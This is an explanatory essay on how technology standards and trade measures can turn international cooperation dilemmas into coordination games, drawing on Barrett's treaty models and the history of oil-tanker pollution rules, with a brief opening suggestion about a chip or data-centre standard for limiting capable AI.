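# Technology standards that turn cooperation dilemmas into coordination games

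## Cooperation dilemmas, coordination games and self-enforcing treaties

No higher authority can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it. Some treaties require members to act against their own interest, while others change the incentives so that each state prefers to comply once enough others do. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, succeeded by changing incentives through its technical standard for oil tankers, and that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did so through its trade restrictions. A common standard for chips or data centers might similarly make each state more willing to limit its most capable AI systems if others do the same.

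Why do states keep some environmental treaties without being forced to, but not others? Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the world had phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals at issue, by 2010, as *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* recounts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, did far worse. CFCs also warm the climate, and *The Paris Agreement*, a set of slides by Barrett, cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol cut greenhouse gases by four to five times the amount that Kyoto aimed for but failed to achieve.

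Kyoto is closer to the norm. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties in many fields and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects.

### The cooperation dilemma

In a cooperation dilemma among many states, each state does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all contribute. This is the prisoners' dilemma with many players instead of two. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a five-player version, in which a player who contributes gives up 5 units and produces a benefit of 2 units for each of the five players, including itself.

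| Number of other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a player who contributes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Payoff to a player who does not | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

In the left-hand column, nobody else contributes. A player who contributes pays 5, gets back 2 and is left with 2, while one who holds back keeps 5. With one other contributor, contributing leaves the player with 4 and holding back leaves 7. These amounts rise to 6 and 9 with two other contributors, 8 and 11 with three, and 10 and 13 in the last column, where all four others contribute. Holding back is worth 3 units more in every column.

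Each player gets 5 if nobody contributes and 10 if everyone does. Five players who each act in their own interest therefore end up with half of what they could have had.

In general, let N be the number of players, α the value of not contributing, β the benefit that one contribution brings to each player, and k the number of others who contribute. A contributor gets β(k + 1) and a non-contributor gets α + βk, so not contributing always yields α − β more. The situation is a dilemma when βN > α > β, which in this example is 10 > 5 > 2.

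Reassurance does not solve this problem, because a state gains 3 by staying out whether it is certain that the other four will contribute or certain that none will. Staying out while others contribute is usually called free riding, because the state enjoys a shared benefit without helping to provide it.

The table also helps explain why trade treaties have the better record. As Barrett and Dannenberg point out, trade takes place between pairs of countries, so a trade agreement among many states is a set of two-player dilemmas. If one country raises its tariffs against another, the injured country can raise its own tariffs against that country alone. But a state that stops protecting the ozone layer to punish one free rider also punishes itself and every other state.

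### The coordination game

In a coordination game, each state's best choice is to do what enough of the others do. Barrett and Dannenberg turn their dilemma into such a game by adding trade. Contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other's goods, while trade within each group stays free. When the players have a lot to gain from trade, the payoffs become as follows:

| Number of other players who comply | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
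|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a player who complies | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Payoff to a player who does not | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

A state that complies alone now gets 2 units, against 17 if it does not comply. Complying is still worse when one other state complies (7 against 16) or two do (12 against 15). It becomes better when three others comply (17 against 14), and its advantage grows when four do (22 against 13). The tipping point, which is the number of other states that must comply before the next one does better by complying, is therefore three.

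Such a game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If all five players comply, a player that stops lowers its payoff from 22 to 13. If none complies, a player that starts lowers its payoff from 17 to 2. Either outcome can last indefinitely, but universal compliance is payoff-dominant because all five players are better off under it.

Players may still fail to reach full compliance. Suppose a player has no idea what the other four will do and treats each as equally likely to comply or refuse. On average two will comply, so the player can expect 12 from complying and 15 from refusing. Refusal is then risk-dominant, meaning it is the safer choice under uncertainty. This is because a player who complies when nobody else does gets 15 units less than by refusing, while one who refuses when everybody else complies gives up only 9, as the two ends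 of the table show. When payoffs are linear, as they are here, compliance is the safer choice only if the tipping point is below half the number of other players.

Cooperation is harder to achieve in a second version of the game, where the gains from trade are smaller. As the number of other players who comply rises from zero to four, a complying player gets 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14 and a refusing player gets 9, 10, 11, 12 or 13. Complying is the better choice only when all four others comply, so one doubtful player can be enough to keep the rest from complying. But even in this harder game, unlike in the dilemma, a state that trusts the others to comply wants to comply as well, so diplomatic assurances can be useful.

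Economists usually draw games of this kind in a diagram that goes back to Thomas Schelling. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with a 1969 magazine report, written after a player had suffered a severe head injury, on why ice hockey players would not individually choose to wear helmets. The reasons reported were vanity, fear of ridicule, and a belief that a helmet put its wearer at a disadvantage. A rule making helmets mandatory would have solved the problem.

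The horizontal axis of a Schelling diagram shows how many other players comply, from none on the left to all on the right. One line shows the payoff to a player who complies, and the other shows the payoff to a player who refuses. At any point along the axis, a player prefers the choice with the higher payoff. In a cooperation dilemma, the line for refusing is higher all the way across, though both lines may slope upwards. The right-hand end of the complying line is higher than the left-hand end of the refusing line, which means that players are better off if all comply than if none do. In a coordination game, the lines cross at a tipping point. To the left of it, refusing gives the higher payoff and compliance falls towards zero, while to the right, complying gives the higher payoff and players move towards full compliance.

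The lines can also cross the other way, with complying on top at the left and refusing on top at the right. Each player then wants to comply only if few others do. Game theorists call this chicken, and it describes many attempts to solve a cooperation dilemma by treaty.

### Why treaties against free riding stay small

A self-enforcing treaty is one that no party gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, works out how large such a treaty can be when the underlying problem is a cooperation dilemma. His model has three stages. First, each state decides for itself whether to join. The members then decide together whether to contribute, based on what is best for the group. Finally, each outsider decides on its own whether to contribute. The model is solved backwards from the last stage, because a state deciding whether to join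 considers what members and outsiders will do afterwards.

With the payoffs in the first table, outsiders hold back because doing so always gives them 3 more than contributing. The members' decision depends on how many they are. A single member would get 2 by contributing and 5 by holding back. Two members would get 4 each by contributing, which is still less than 5. Three would get 6 each, so they contribute, and the two outsiders get 11 each.

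A fourth state would get 8 by joining and 11 by staying out, so it stays out. If one of the three members left, the other two would no longer find it worthwhile to contribute, and the state that left would get 5 instead of 6, so it stays in. The treaty is therefore stable at three members. Joining it is a game of chicken, in which every state would rather stay out but does better by joining if too few others do.

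Barrett's formula gives the number of members as the smallest whole number greater than the cost of contributing divided by the benefit of one contribution to one state. Here the cost is 5 and the benefit is 2, which gives 2.5, so there are three members. Barrett and Dannenberg note that, with these payoffs, the result is the same for any number of players from three upwards. Among five states, three contributors secure 15 of the 25 units that full cooperation would add. Among 200 states with the same payoffs, they would secure 1.5 percent of the possible gain.

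Large treaties can hold in this model, but mostly where they achieve little. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 states sustain full cooperation. Each state gives up 149 units to contribute, and each contribution gives every state 1 unit. When all of them contribute, each state is only 1 unit better off than with no treaty. Where contributing would bring much larger net gains, membership tends to be smaller, because even a small group then gains enough to keep contributing without the free riders.

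Barrett argues that five states cannot sustain full cooperation by threatening to punish a free rider in later years, because the threat is not believable. Suppose that all five threaten to stop contributing for good if any one of them stops. A state that believed this would keep contributing, since 10 every year is better than 13 for one year and 5 every year after that. But once one state has stopped, the remaining four get 8 each if they carry on and 5 if they carry out the threat. Since diplomats can always meet again, the four will agree to carry on. When Barrett solves the repeated game on the condition that threats must survive such renegotiation, these payoffs again allow full cooperation among at most three states.

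Barrett acknowledges that full cooperation could always hold without the assumption about renegotiation, and that he treats all states as identical when they plainly are not. The figure of three is specific to one payoff table, but the weakness of the threat carries over to real treaties. A group that punishes a free rider by withdrawing a shared benefit also hurts itself, and the more the benefit is worth, the less willing the group will be to withdraw it.

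The model assumes that every state that signs a treaty obeys it, but free riding still keeps the treaty small. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that customary law obliges states to comply with the treaties they have joined, and most do. It does not oblige them to join, and a state may leave if it gives proper notice. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* cites the Canadian government's 2013 withdrawals from the UN Convention to Combat Desertification and the International Tropical Timber Organization to show how easily governments can leave.

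### Good at coordination, bad at enforcement

Barrett's general thesis, stated in his slides on the Paris Agreement, is that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. He complains there that climate negotiators have repeatedly treated their problem as a prisoners' dilemma and relied on voluntary contributions. In his article *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016), he concedes that coordination may fall short of the ideal outcome but holds that it nearly always works better than the alternatives.

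One reason to believe him is that treaties have a ready way to coordinate states, a clause that brings the agreement into force only once a set number have ratified it. In the coordination game above, negotiators could set that number at three. A state that ratifies early then runs no risk of complying alone, because it isn't bound until two others have ratified. Once three have, the fourth state gets 17 by joining and 14 by staying out, and the fifth gets 22 by joining and 13 by staying out. The same clause is far weaker in the cooperation dilemma. Negotiators could require all five states to ratify, but the fifth would know that if it refused, the other four would do better to drop the requirement and contribute anyway, for 8 each instead of 5.

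"Very good" may still be too strong. Caparrós and Finus review experiments on weakest-link games, in which the lowest contribution sets the result for everyone, and conclude that players do not automatically solve even pure coordination problems, even when they are all alike. The two halves of the thesis are also harder to separate than the slogan suggests. Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that might make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Barrett himself counts trade restrictions among such mechanisms in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), and a trade restriction produces the coordination game in the second table. It is more useful to distinguish punishments that states would rather not carry out from arrangements that they will want to keep up once enough of them take part.

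States can face a coordination game in two ways. The problem may already have that form, as with smallpox. In the model in Ruhr University Bochum's (2021) lecture slides on Barrett's article, a country that eliminates the disease at home while it persists abroad gains too little to justify the cost. If every country eliminates it, each gains a further benefit that makes the effort worthwhile. The tipping point is reached only when all other countries have eliminated the disease.

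Climate change might have the same form if a known threshold separated tolerable warming from catastrophe, a case that Barrett (2012) analyzes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. Each state would then want to do its part if the others did theirs. But the threshold has to be known rather precisely. The experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, together with earlier ones, suggest that scientists might have to narrow the uncertainty to somewhere between 30 and 10 percent of the threshold's value before fear of crossing it led to collective action.

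When a problem is not already a coordination game, negotiators can try to create one. In the treaties Barrett's 1999 article describes, joining becomes a coordination game, while the underlying problem remains a dilemma. A state still saves money by polluting, and its neighbors still suffer, but a state that stays outside the treaty now loses something else it values, and loses more of it as others join. The Montreal Protocol did this by banning trade in CFCs with non-members. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, MARPOL did it with a tanker standard that became more attractive as others adopted it, and that coastal states had reason to support by barring non-compliant tankers from their ports.

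## How switching technology can change the game between countries

A treaty can pressure outsiders by closing ports or markets to them. Some technologies create similar pressure without any penalty, because they become cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt them. In his 2008 article, Barrett imagines two technologies. Every country uses technology A, which is cheap and polluting. Technology B is clean but more expensive. A country that switches to B alone faces what he calls a double penalty, because it pays for a benefit that goes mostly to others, as in any cooperation dilemma, and pays far more than it would if others had switched too. No country will go first, but if enough countries switch, the rest may find it in their interest to switch as well, even though they could still free ride.

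### The technology switch game

Barrett models this mathematically in *Getting to Zero*, a 2022 set of slides on climate treaties. Technology B eliminates emissions, while technology A can only reduce them, and each further cut costs more. With A, a country that considers only its own interest will tax emissions at the damage they do to itself. If N countries suffer equally, the best tax for the group is N times as high, so they face a cooperation dilemma.

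Let k be the number of other countries that switch to B, and b the value to each country of eliminating one country's emissions. Countries that keep A still cut a share q of their emissions out of self-interest. A country that switches then gets

b(k + 1) + bq(N − k − 1) − c(N − rk)

The first term is the value of the emissions that the switching countries eliminate, and the second is the value of the smaller cuts that the remaining countries make. The last term is the cost of switching, which is cN for a country that switches alone and falls by cr for each additional country that switches. A country that keeps A gets bk + bq(N − k), minus the cost of its own smaller cuts.

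The parameter r measures the returns to adoption. If r is positive, B has increasing returns and gets cheaper as it spreads. If r is zero, the cost stays the same, and if r is negative, B gets more expensive. Technology A has a similar parameter. Barrett credits the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) for this treatment of returns. Barrett also cites an estimate that Norway's promotion of electric vehicles costs about €1,370 per tonne of carbon dioxide, as an example of how much an early adopter may pay.

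The game becomes simpler if countries that keep A cut nothing. Write C for the cost of switching alone and s for the amount by which each other adopter reduces it. Switching costs C − sk and brings the country itself a benefit of b, so it pays when b is greater than C − sk. Rearranged, this gives

k > (C − b)/s

and the right-hand side is the tipping point. The following numbers are only an illustration. There are ten countries, switching alone costs 9, and each switch is worth 2 to every country.

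| Number of other countries that switch | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a country that keeps A | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Payoff to a country that switches, if s = 1 | −7 | −1 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Payoff to a country that switches, if s = 0.5 | −7 | −2 | 3 | 8 | 10.5 | 13 | 15.5 |

With s = 1, the formula gives a tipping point of seven. A country is indifferent when exactly seven others have switched, and it prefers to switch once eight have. The countries are therefore in a coordination game, in which each country gets 20 if all switch and nothing if none do.

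With s = 0.5, the formula gives a threshold of 14 other countries, but there are only nine. Even the last country to switch would pay 4.5 for a benefit of 2. If all ten switched, each would get 15.5 instead of nothing, but each does better by keeping A whatever the others do. The dilemma therefore remains even though B has increasing returns. The game changes only if s is greater than (C − b)/(N − 1), which here is 7/9, or about 0.78.

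Barrett draws several versions of the game. In one, countries still face a dilemma if B's payoff curve is low, but they face a coordination game if it is high enough. In that coordination game, all countries switching to B is stable and the best outcome available, but a country that switches when few others do loses heavily. In another version, the tipping point is low, and switching is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In another, all countries switching is stable and leaves them better off than if they acted separately with A, but worse off than if they cooperated fully with A.

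### A treaty that binds at the tipping point

In the illustration with s = 1, keeping A is the risk-dominant choice, because the tipping point of seven is more than half of the nine other countries. A treaty can remove the risk of switching when too few others do. Barrett describes one with the same three stages as his model of self-enforcing treaties, but in this one every country joins and switches. The members switch only if there are enough of them to reach the tipping point, and by then any outsider will want to switch too.

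As in the earlier game with tariffs, an entry-into-force clause makes it safe to sign early. The clause could set the threshold at nine countries, so that no country is bound unless at least eight others are too. The ninth country to sign would then raise its payoff from 0 to 17, and the tenth from 18 to 20.

The clause also stops countries from settling for too small a treaty. Without it, four countries could gain by switching together, because each would get 2 instead of nothing. The other six would get 8 each and have no reason to join, since a fifth member would get only 5. The result would be the kind of small treaty that free riding usually produces, even though all ten countries could have switched.

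Conditional promises achieve much less when the underlying game is still a dilemma. Barrett recalls that in 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, adopt the same tax. They refused, and the Community dropped it. Before the Kyoto negotiations, European officials offered to cut emissions by 15 percent if the other OECD countries did the same, and later settled for 8 percent. Kyoto also had a threshold for entry into force, but Barrett thinks the threshold did little to change behavior.

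### Why costs fall as more countries adopt

Whether a technology has a tipping point depends on what makes it cheaper or more useful. Compatibility is the source of tipping closest to a strict network effect. A ship needs the right fuel in every port it visits, and an electric car needs somewhere to charge. In 2008 Barrett suggested a standard for container ships powered by hydrogen. Ports would have to supply the fuel, and governments would ban ships above a certain size that did not use it. As more countries imposed the standard, others would have more reason to impose it too. Shipping suited the idea partly because ports are often close to refineries that already produce hydrogen, so the first adopters would not have to build the whole supply from scratch.

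Unit costs fall as factories get larger (economies of scale) and as producers gain experience (learning by doing). Both effects depend on how much producers make and sell, so one large country can matter more than many small ones. A country that abandons a common fuel loses the benefits of compatibility with the network, but a country that lets others buy solar panels at the high early prices can still buy them for less later. Countries are therefore tempted to wait even when the last one to switch would gain by switching. Cost reductions from learning are likely to last, however, so early adopters may not need to keep supporting the technology.

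By one estimate that Barrett cites, public and private research accounts for 59 percent of the fall in the cost of solar panels, while economies of scale account for 22 percent and learning by doing for 7 percent, together less than a third. If other technologies resemble solar panels, a steep fall in price is weak evidence that adoption by other countries caused it, and a negotiator who estimated s from the price curve would expect the tipping point to be lower than it is.

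Countries may also benefit directly from switching. *Catalytic Cooperation* (Hale, 2018) lists three features that distinguish efforts to limit climate change from the standard tragedy of the commons: increasing returns, differences in what countries want, and private benefits that can accompany the shared one. For instance, replacing gasoline may also clean the air in a country's own cities. In the illustration with s = 1, raising a country's own benefit from 2 to 4 would lower its tipping point from seven to five.

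When a technology does not reward common adoption strongly enough, a treaty has to add rewards or penalties. An aluminum smelter, for example, does not have to be compatible with smelters abroad the way a ship has to be compatible with foreign ports. Barrett still considers aluminum a good candidate for a separate agreement because only 12 countries account for 82 percent of production, but he would enforce the agreement with trade restrictions.

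### Research that changes the game

Governments usually fund research to make a technology cheaper. Barrett adds the strategic reason that research may turn a dilemma into a coordination game. In his model, countries first decide how much to spend on research and then whether to switch. Each extra unit of research spending lowers the whole cost of switching by the same percentage.

Research that lowers costs can change countries' choices abruptly. In the illustration with s = 0.5, the last country to switch pays 4.5 for a benefit of 2. If research halves all costs, that country still pays 2.25, so every country keeps A and the research has no strategic value. If research cuts costs by 60 percent, the last country pays 1.8 and wants to switch. Universal switching is now stable, but only barely, because each country gains from switching only if all nine others switch.

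Where countries already face a coordination game, research can make coordination easier. With s = 1, cutting all costs to a third lowers the tipping point from seven to three. Switching then becomes risk-dominant, because three is less than half of nine. If research brought the cost below 2 even for a country switching alone, each country would switch regardless of what the others did, and no treaty would be necessary.

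Somebody still has to pay for the research. With the 60 percent cut, each country would get 18.2 if all switched. Research costing more than that would be too expensive for any one country, but all ten together would gain if it cost less than 182. Barrett concludes that countries need to fund research jointly in such cases, although they may not all have to contribute. He assumes that they will then coordinate on the better outcome. If they doubted that, they would have less reason to pay for the research.

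Barrett's earlier article, *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), was more pessimistic. *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) summarizes his finding that treaties on new technologies generally do no better than treaties on emission cuts, except when the technology has increasing returns. Countries may manage to fund the research, because no country wants to make the project fail by withholding its contribution. Adopting the resulting technology is harder. If adoption always costs a country more than it gains from its own adoption, however many others adopt, the countries face another cooperation dilemma.

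Hoel and de Zeeuw reply that research can also lower the cost of adoption, and that this may support a much larger treaty without any network effect. In their numerical example, there are 20 countries and each adoption is worth 1 to every country. The cost of adopting is 225 divided by total spending on research. If the countries spend 225 in total, adoption costs 1 and each is willing to adopt on its own. They could do this without a treaty if each spent 11.25 on research, which would leave each with 7.75 after paying for research and adoption. Under the best joint plan, they would spend only 67 in total on research, and each would be left with 13.29.

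A treaty among 16 of the countries does better than the arrangement without a treaty. Its members together spend 60 on research, adopt the technology at a cost of 3.75 each, and end up with 8.5 each. The four outsiders do not adopt and get 16 each. If one member left, the other 15 would get about 7.25 each if they continued, so they would rather dissolve the treaty and return to the arrangement worth 7.75. The country that left would then also get 7.75 instead of 8.5, so no member leaves.

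This improvement depends on what countries expect to happen if the treaty collapses. Hoel and de Zeeuw acknowledge that, without a treaty, no research and no adoption is also a stable outcome. If countries expected that outcome, the stable treaty in the example would have ten members, each gaining only 0.51. The larger treaty holds because its members expect that, if it failed, countries would voluntarily spend almost four times as much on research as the treaty does. Their reply shows that a large treaty can form without increasing returns, but its members must be quite confident that countries would fund the research voluntarily.

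Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, points out that a country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so other countries will push it to accept a lower emission limit. Countries that foresee this invest less before they negotiate. In his model, a series of short agreements can leave countries worse off than no agreement, while a long one lets them invest without having to renegotiate soon afterwards. Investment can also help a treaty last, because a country with plenty of clean energy gains less from breaking its promise to limit emissions. Where it is hard to get countries to keep that promise, Harstad finds that they should invest more than they would in an ideal world.

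### Which countries have to move first

Some countries' decisions to switch may influence the others far more than those of other countries. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) defines a tipping set as the smallest group of players who can lead everyone else to switch by switching first. Such a group exists in games with "increasing differences", where each player who switches raises the gain from switching for the rest. In the ten-country illustration with s = 1, any eight countries form a tipping set.

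Heal and Kunreuther give two examples with ten players. In both, a player who joins gets a payoff equal to the number of other players who have joined. In the first example, staying out is worth 0.5 to everybody. Once any player joins, joining is worth 1 to each of the others, so they join too. In the second, staying out is worth 0.91 to player 1, 1.82 to player 2, and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. If player 10 joins, joining is worth 1 to player 1, who therefore joins. Joining is then worth 2 to player 2, who also joins, and the cascade continues until everyone has joined. Only player 10 can start this cascade.

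Heal and Kunreuther treat universal joining as stable in both examples, but their numbers for the second make it not quite stable. When all the others have joined, player 10 gets 9 by joining and 9.1 by staying out. The others would have to keep paying it a little over 0.1 to stay, and its departure would undo the cascade. In real negotiations, the country with the most influence over the others may also be the one that gains most from staying out.

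Heal and Kunreuther's main historical case is the move from leaded to unleaded gasoline, which involved fixed costs for finding a substitute for lead, adapting refineries and modifying engines. The United States moved first and solved the additive and engine problems. Japanese and European carmakers exported so many cars there that they had to build suitable engines anyway, so other countries had little left to pay for beyond adapting their refineries. Italian refineries and gas stations began supplying unleaded fuel several years before Italy formally adopted it, because German tourists' cars needed it. Heal and Kunreuther admit that there are no formal studies of how much this lowered Italy's costs. They also leave out how much each country wanted to remove lead for the sake of its own citizens, which would have lowered the tipping point too.

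Heal and Kunreuther give three conditions for a tipping set to exist in a climate treaty. The cost of joining must fall as more countries join, the cost of staying out must not fall, and at some level of membership staying out must cost more than joining. They argue that the first condition is plausible, since members can share the cost of developing technology and will worry less about losing industry to competitors outside the treaty. But they assume that members and non-members benefit equally from a better climate, so the last condition requires either some other cost of staying out, such as a tariff on carbon-intensive imports, or a clean technology that becomes cheaper outright.

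The European Union had already adopted climate policies and urged others to follow, so Heal and Kunreuther conclude that it was not a tipping set on its own. They thought it might form one with China. European subsidies had created demand for solar panels, and new Chinese factories had helped bring the price down from $8 to under $2 per watt in two years. Most people also expected carbon-intensive industry to move to China, so its membership would have eased fears of leakage.

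### What a standard may cost

A technology standard prescribes how countries must reduce a harm. Economists usually prefer a carbon tax or a market in emission permits because these let each polluter find the cheapest way to cut emissions. If countries or firms differ, a uniform standard will force some of them to spend more than necessary for the same reduction.

Barrett thinks that cost can be worth paying. The Kyoto Protocol set combined limits on six kinds of greenhouse gas so that countries could cut whichever was cheapest. This also made the whole agreement only as enforceable as its weakest part, and Barrett argues that separate agreements could have cut emissions further. Johannes Urpelainen's *Enforcing international environmental cooperation* (2010) describes a similar trade-off, in which market instruments cost less but standards strengthen countries' collective power to enforce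 an agreement.

A technology standard should be compared with the treaty that countries would otherwise keep. Barrett and Dannenberg began with a five-player dilemma in which a self-enforcing treaty had three members and secured 15 of the 25 units available. A standard that all five adopted could waste up to two-fifths of the 25 units and still do as well. With more countries and the same payoffs, it could waste far more. The standard loses this advantage if a cheaper approach can also attract broad participation.

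Barrett's *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* considers both ordinary emission cuts, which become more expensive as countries make more of them, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air at a high but constant cost. Under some circumstances, countries do better with a treaty that is not cost-effective. Under others, they prefer a cost-effective treaty, and the availability of the machines then makes them cooperate considerably more on ordinary cuts.

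Governments may also choose the wrong technology. In 2008 Barrett proposed hydrogen as the fuel for a new shipping standard, but in his 2022 slides he lists ammonia made with hydrogen, which would require changes to engines, ships and ports. If governments had imposed the earlier proposal, they might have paid for one set of ships and fuel stations and then wanted another.

Increasing returns would make such a mistake hard to correct. They keep countries from going back to A once every country uses B, but the first country to try something better may again lose heavily by moving alone. Economists call this lock-in, and Barrett's 2006 article cites Robin Cowan's study of it in nuclear reactors. Countries can escape if they coordinate again on a new standard. Barrett notes that the rules for oil tankers changed in this way, first requiring separate ballast tanks and later double hulls.

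## From limits on oil discharge to a standard for tankers

Separate ballast tanks address pollution that oil tankers cause in normal operation. An empty tanker floats too high to sail safely, so after unloading it takes on seawater as ballast. Heaver and Waters (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Controls on the Discharge of Oil at Sea*, put the amount at 20 percent of the ship's deadweight (roughly the weight of cargo it can carry) in good weather and about 50 percent in rough seas. Tankers at the time usually had clean ballast tanks for only about 10 percent. A 200,000-ton tanker might therefore need 40,000 to 100,000 tons of water and have clean tanks for 20,000. The rest of the water went into cargo tanks that had just held oil.

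On the way to the next loading port, the crew washed other cargo tanks with jets of seawater and filled them with clean ballast. They then pumped the dirty ballast and the washings overboard. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that about 0.4 percent of a cargo clings to the tanks, or 400 tons of oil per voyage for an average tanker. Heavy, waxy crude can leave up to three times as much. Heaver and Waters expected washing half the tanks of a 200,000-ton ship to produce 300 to 1,000 tons of oil.

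The Office of Technology Assessment's *Oil Transportation by Tankers* (1975), a report to the U.S. Congress, gives an estimate that the world's tankers discharged 1.08 million tons of oil in normal operation in 1973. Tanker accidents released about 200,000 tons a year, and all sources on land and at sea released about 6.1 million. The estimate for normal operation is rough because analysts extrapolated it from the few ships that kept records, and some other estimates were much higher.

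Owners dumped the mixture at sea because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. The oil killed seabirds and fouled beaches, often in countries that had no control over the ship. According to Mitchell, countries with strong shipping interests had little desire to regulate the industry, while those with strong environmental interests had little ability to do so.

### The first limits on discharge

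Britain called the conference that produced the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* (1954), known as OILPOL. It restricted discharges of mixtures containing at least 100 parts of oil per million. As amended in 1962, it barred these discharges within 50 or 100 miles of various coasts and in zones such as the North Sea and the Baltic. The amendments also banned them everywhere for large ships ordered after the amendments took effect, but nobody had the technology to make that ban work.

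In 1969, governments took a different approach and agreed that a tanker could discharge oil if it was under way, was more than 50 miles from land, and released no more than 60 liters per mile and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole ballast voyage. For a 200,000-ton ship, the last limit comes to about 13 tons.

The limit on the total was much stricter than the limit on the rate. At 60 liters per mile, the rate limit alone would have let an average tanker dump all 400 tons of its waste oil on a voyage of about 7,800 miles or more. Tankers carried about 1.7 billion tons of oil in 1973. If all of them had met the total limit, they would have discharged about 113,000 tons, roughly a tenth of what they are thought to have discharged.

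By November 1973, only 20 of the 32 countries needed had accepted the 1969 amendments, and several governments were holding out for a complete ban. The amendments took effect in January 1978, four weeks before another conference adopted equipment rules that would become more important.

### Three ways to keep the oil out of the sea

The 1969 limits were set on the assumption that tankers would use load-on-top, a method the industry had introduced in the mid-1960s. The crew lets the dirty ballast settle, pumps out the water from under the oil, and moves what remains into a holding tank with the tank washings. After more water settles there, the crew discharges it overboard and loads the next cargo on top of the remaining oil.

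With load-on-top, the residue may take up between 0.4 percent and just over 1 percent of a tanker's cargo capacity, and the refinery that receives the cargo must accept some salt water in it. A study for the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), the United Nations shipping agency, put the cost of better washing systems, separators and monitors for the entire 1971 world fleet at about $390 million. Spread over several years, that cost would hardly have changed freight rates. The study found that load-on-top could keep discharges well within the 1969 limits.

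Load-on-top relied heavily on the crew, who often had to judge when the water going overboard had become too oily. Reese, a writer on maritime and naval affairs, adds that it may not work in bad weather or on trips shorter than about three days, because the oil and water need time to separate. By the early 1970s, about 80 percent of tankers used it. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed a quarter of the oil discharged in normal operation to these ships and three-quarters to the other 20 percent. On those figures, the average tanker without load-on-top released about 12 times as much oil as the average tanker with it.

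Crude oil washing reduces the residue in a tanker before it leaves port. During unloading, the crew sprays the tanks with some of the cargo instead of seawater, and most of the clinging oil goes ashore with the rest. *Crude Oil Washing* (Barker and Allsop, 1981) explains that the method became standard on very large tankers because it saved time compared with washing with water. It also left much less oil on board and stopped sludge from building up, so owners had their own reasons to use it.

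Segregated ballast tanks go further by keeping ballast water separate from oil. The ship no longer produces dirty ballast, although it still has to wash its cargo tanks occasionally. But it has to be larger to carry the same amount of oil. The IMCO study estimated that the break-even freight rate would rise by 3 to 25 percent, depending on the size of the ship and the amount of ballast space. Abrahamsson (1977), in *The marine environment and ocean shipping*, cites estimates that a tanker would lose 30 to 35 percent of its carrying capacity and cost 5 to 27 percent more to build. According to Mitchell, the tanks added $5 million to the cost of each ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful operation of an ordinary tanker could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage.

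One cheaper way to deal with ballast was for tankers to clean their ballast tanks before leaving the unloading port and pump the oily water ashore, which would add about 1 percent to freight rates. Heaver and Waters also doubted uniform standards, as economists usually do, because the damage and the costs varied with the ship and the route.

### Why the limits were hard to enforce

Governments had to detect an illegal discharge before they could punish the ship responsible. Fawcett, in *Who Calls the Shots on Ships' Pollution?*, recalls that in 1970 his U.S. Navy ship came across a yellow-green stain about 800 miles from the nearest land. Over the next couple of days, the ship gained on the source, a tanker washing its tanks. Such encounters were rare. According to Reese, some tankers cleaned their tanks at night near the wrecks of other tankers. U.S. Coast Guard planes routinely watched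 for oil until 1987, when the service shifted its attention to drug smuggling.

A slick behind a ship did not prove a violation either, because an observer in a plane could not readily tell whether the ship was releasing 50 liters per mile or 70. Only the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, could prosecute violations of that limit. Around 1990, ships registered in Liberia, Panama and Cyprus made up 43 percent of the tonnage in the main tanker fleets, and a registry that competes for shipowners' business has little to gain from taking them to court.

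The limit on total discharge looked easier to enforce, because an inspector could safely assume that a tanker arriving at a loading port with clean tanks had dumped too much oil on the way. But this left the inspections to oil-exporting states, and Heaver and Waters observed that those states lagged furthest behind in building facilities to receive oily waste. Some of the earlier breaches were largely unavoidable, since ports and ships in the 1960s lacked the equipment to comply.

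MARPOL, the 1973 convention that replaced OILPOL, kept limits of this kind and added rules on equipment. Mitchell describes how states could enforce each of them:

| Rule | How a state could find a breach | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| No visible trace of oil within 50 miles of the coast | Aircraft or patrol ships | Courts of the state that found it |
| At most 60 liters per mile elsewhere | Aircraft or patrol ships | Courts of the flag state |
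| At most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per ballast voyage | Inspection at the loading port | Courts of the inspecting state or the flag state |
| Required equipment on board | Inspection in any port or during construction | The inspecting state, which could prosecute or detain the ship |

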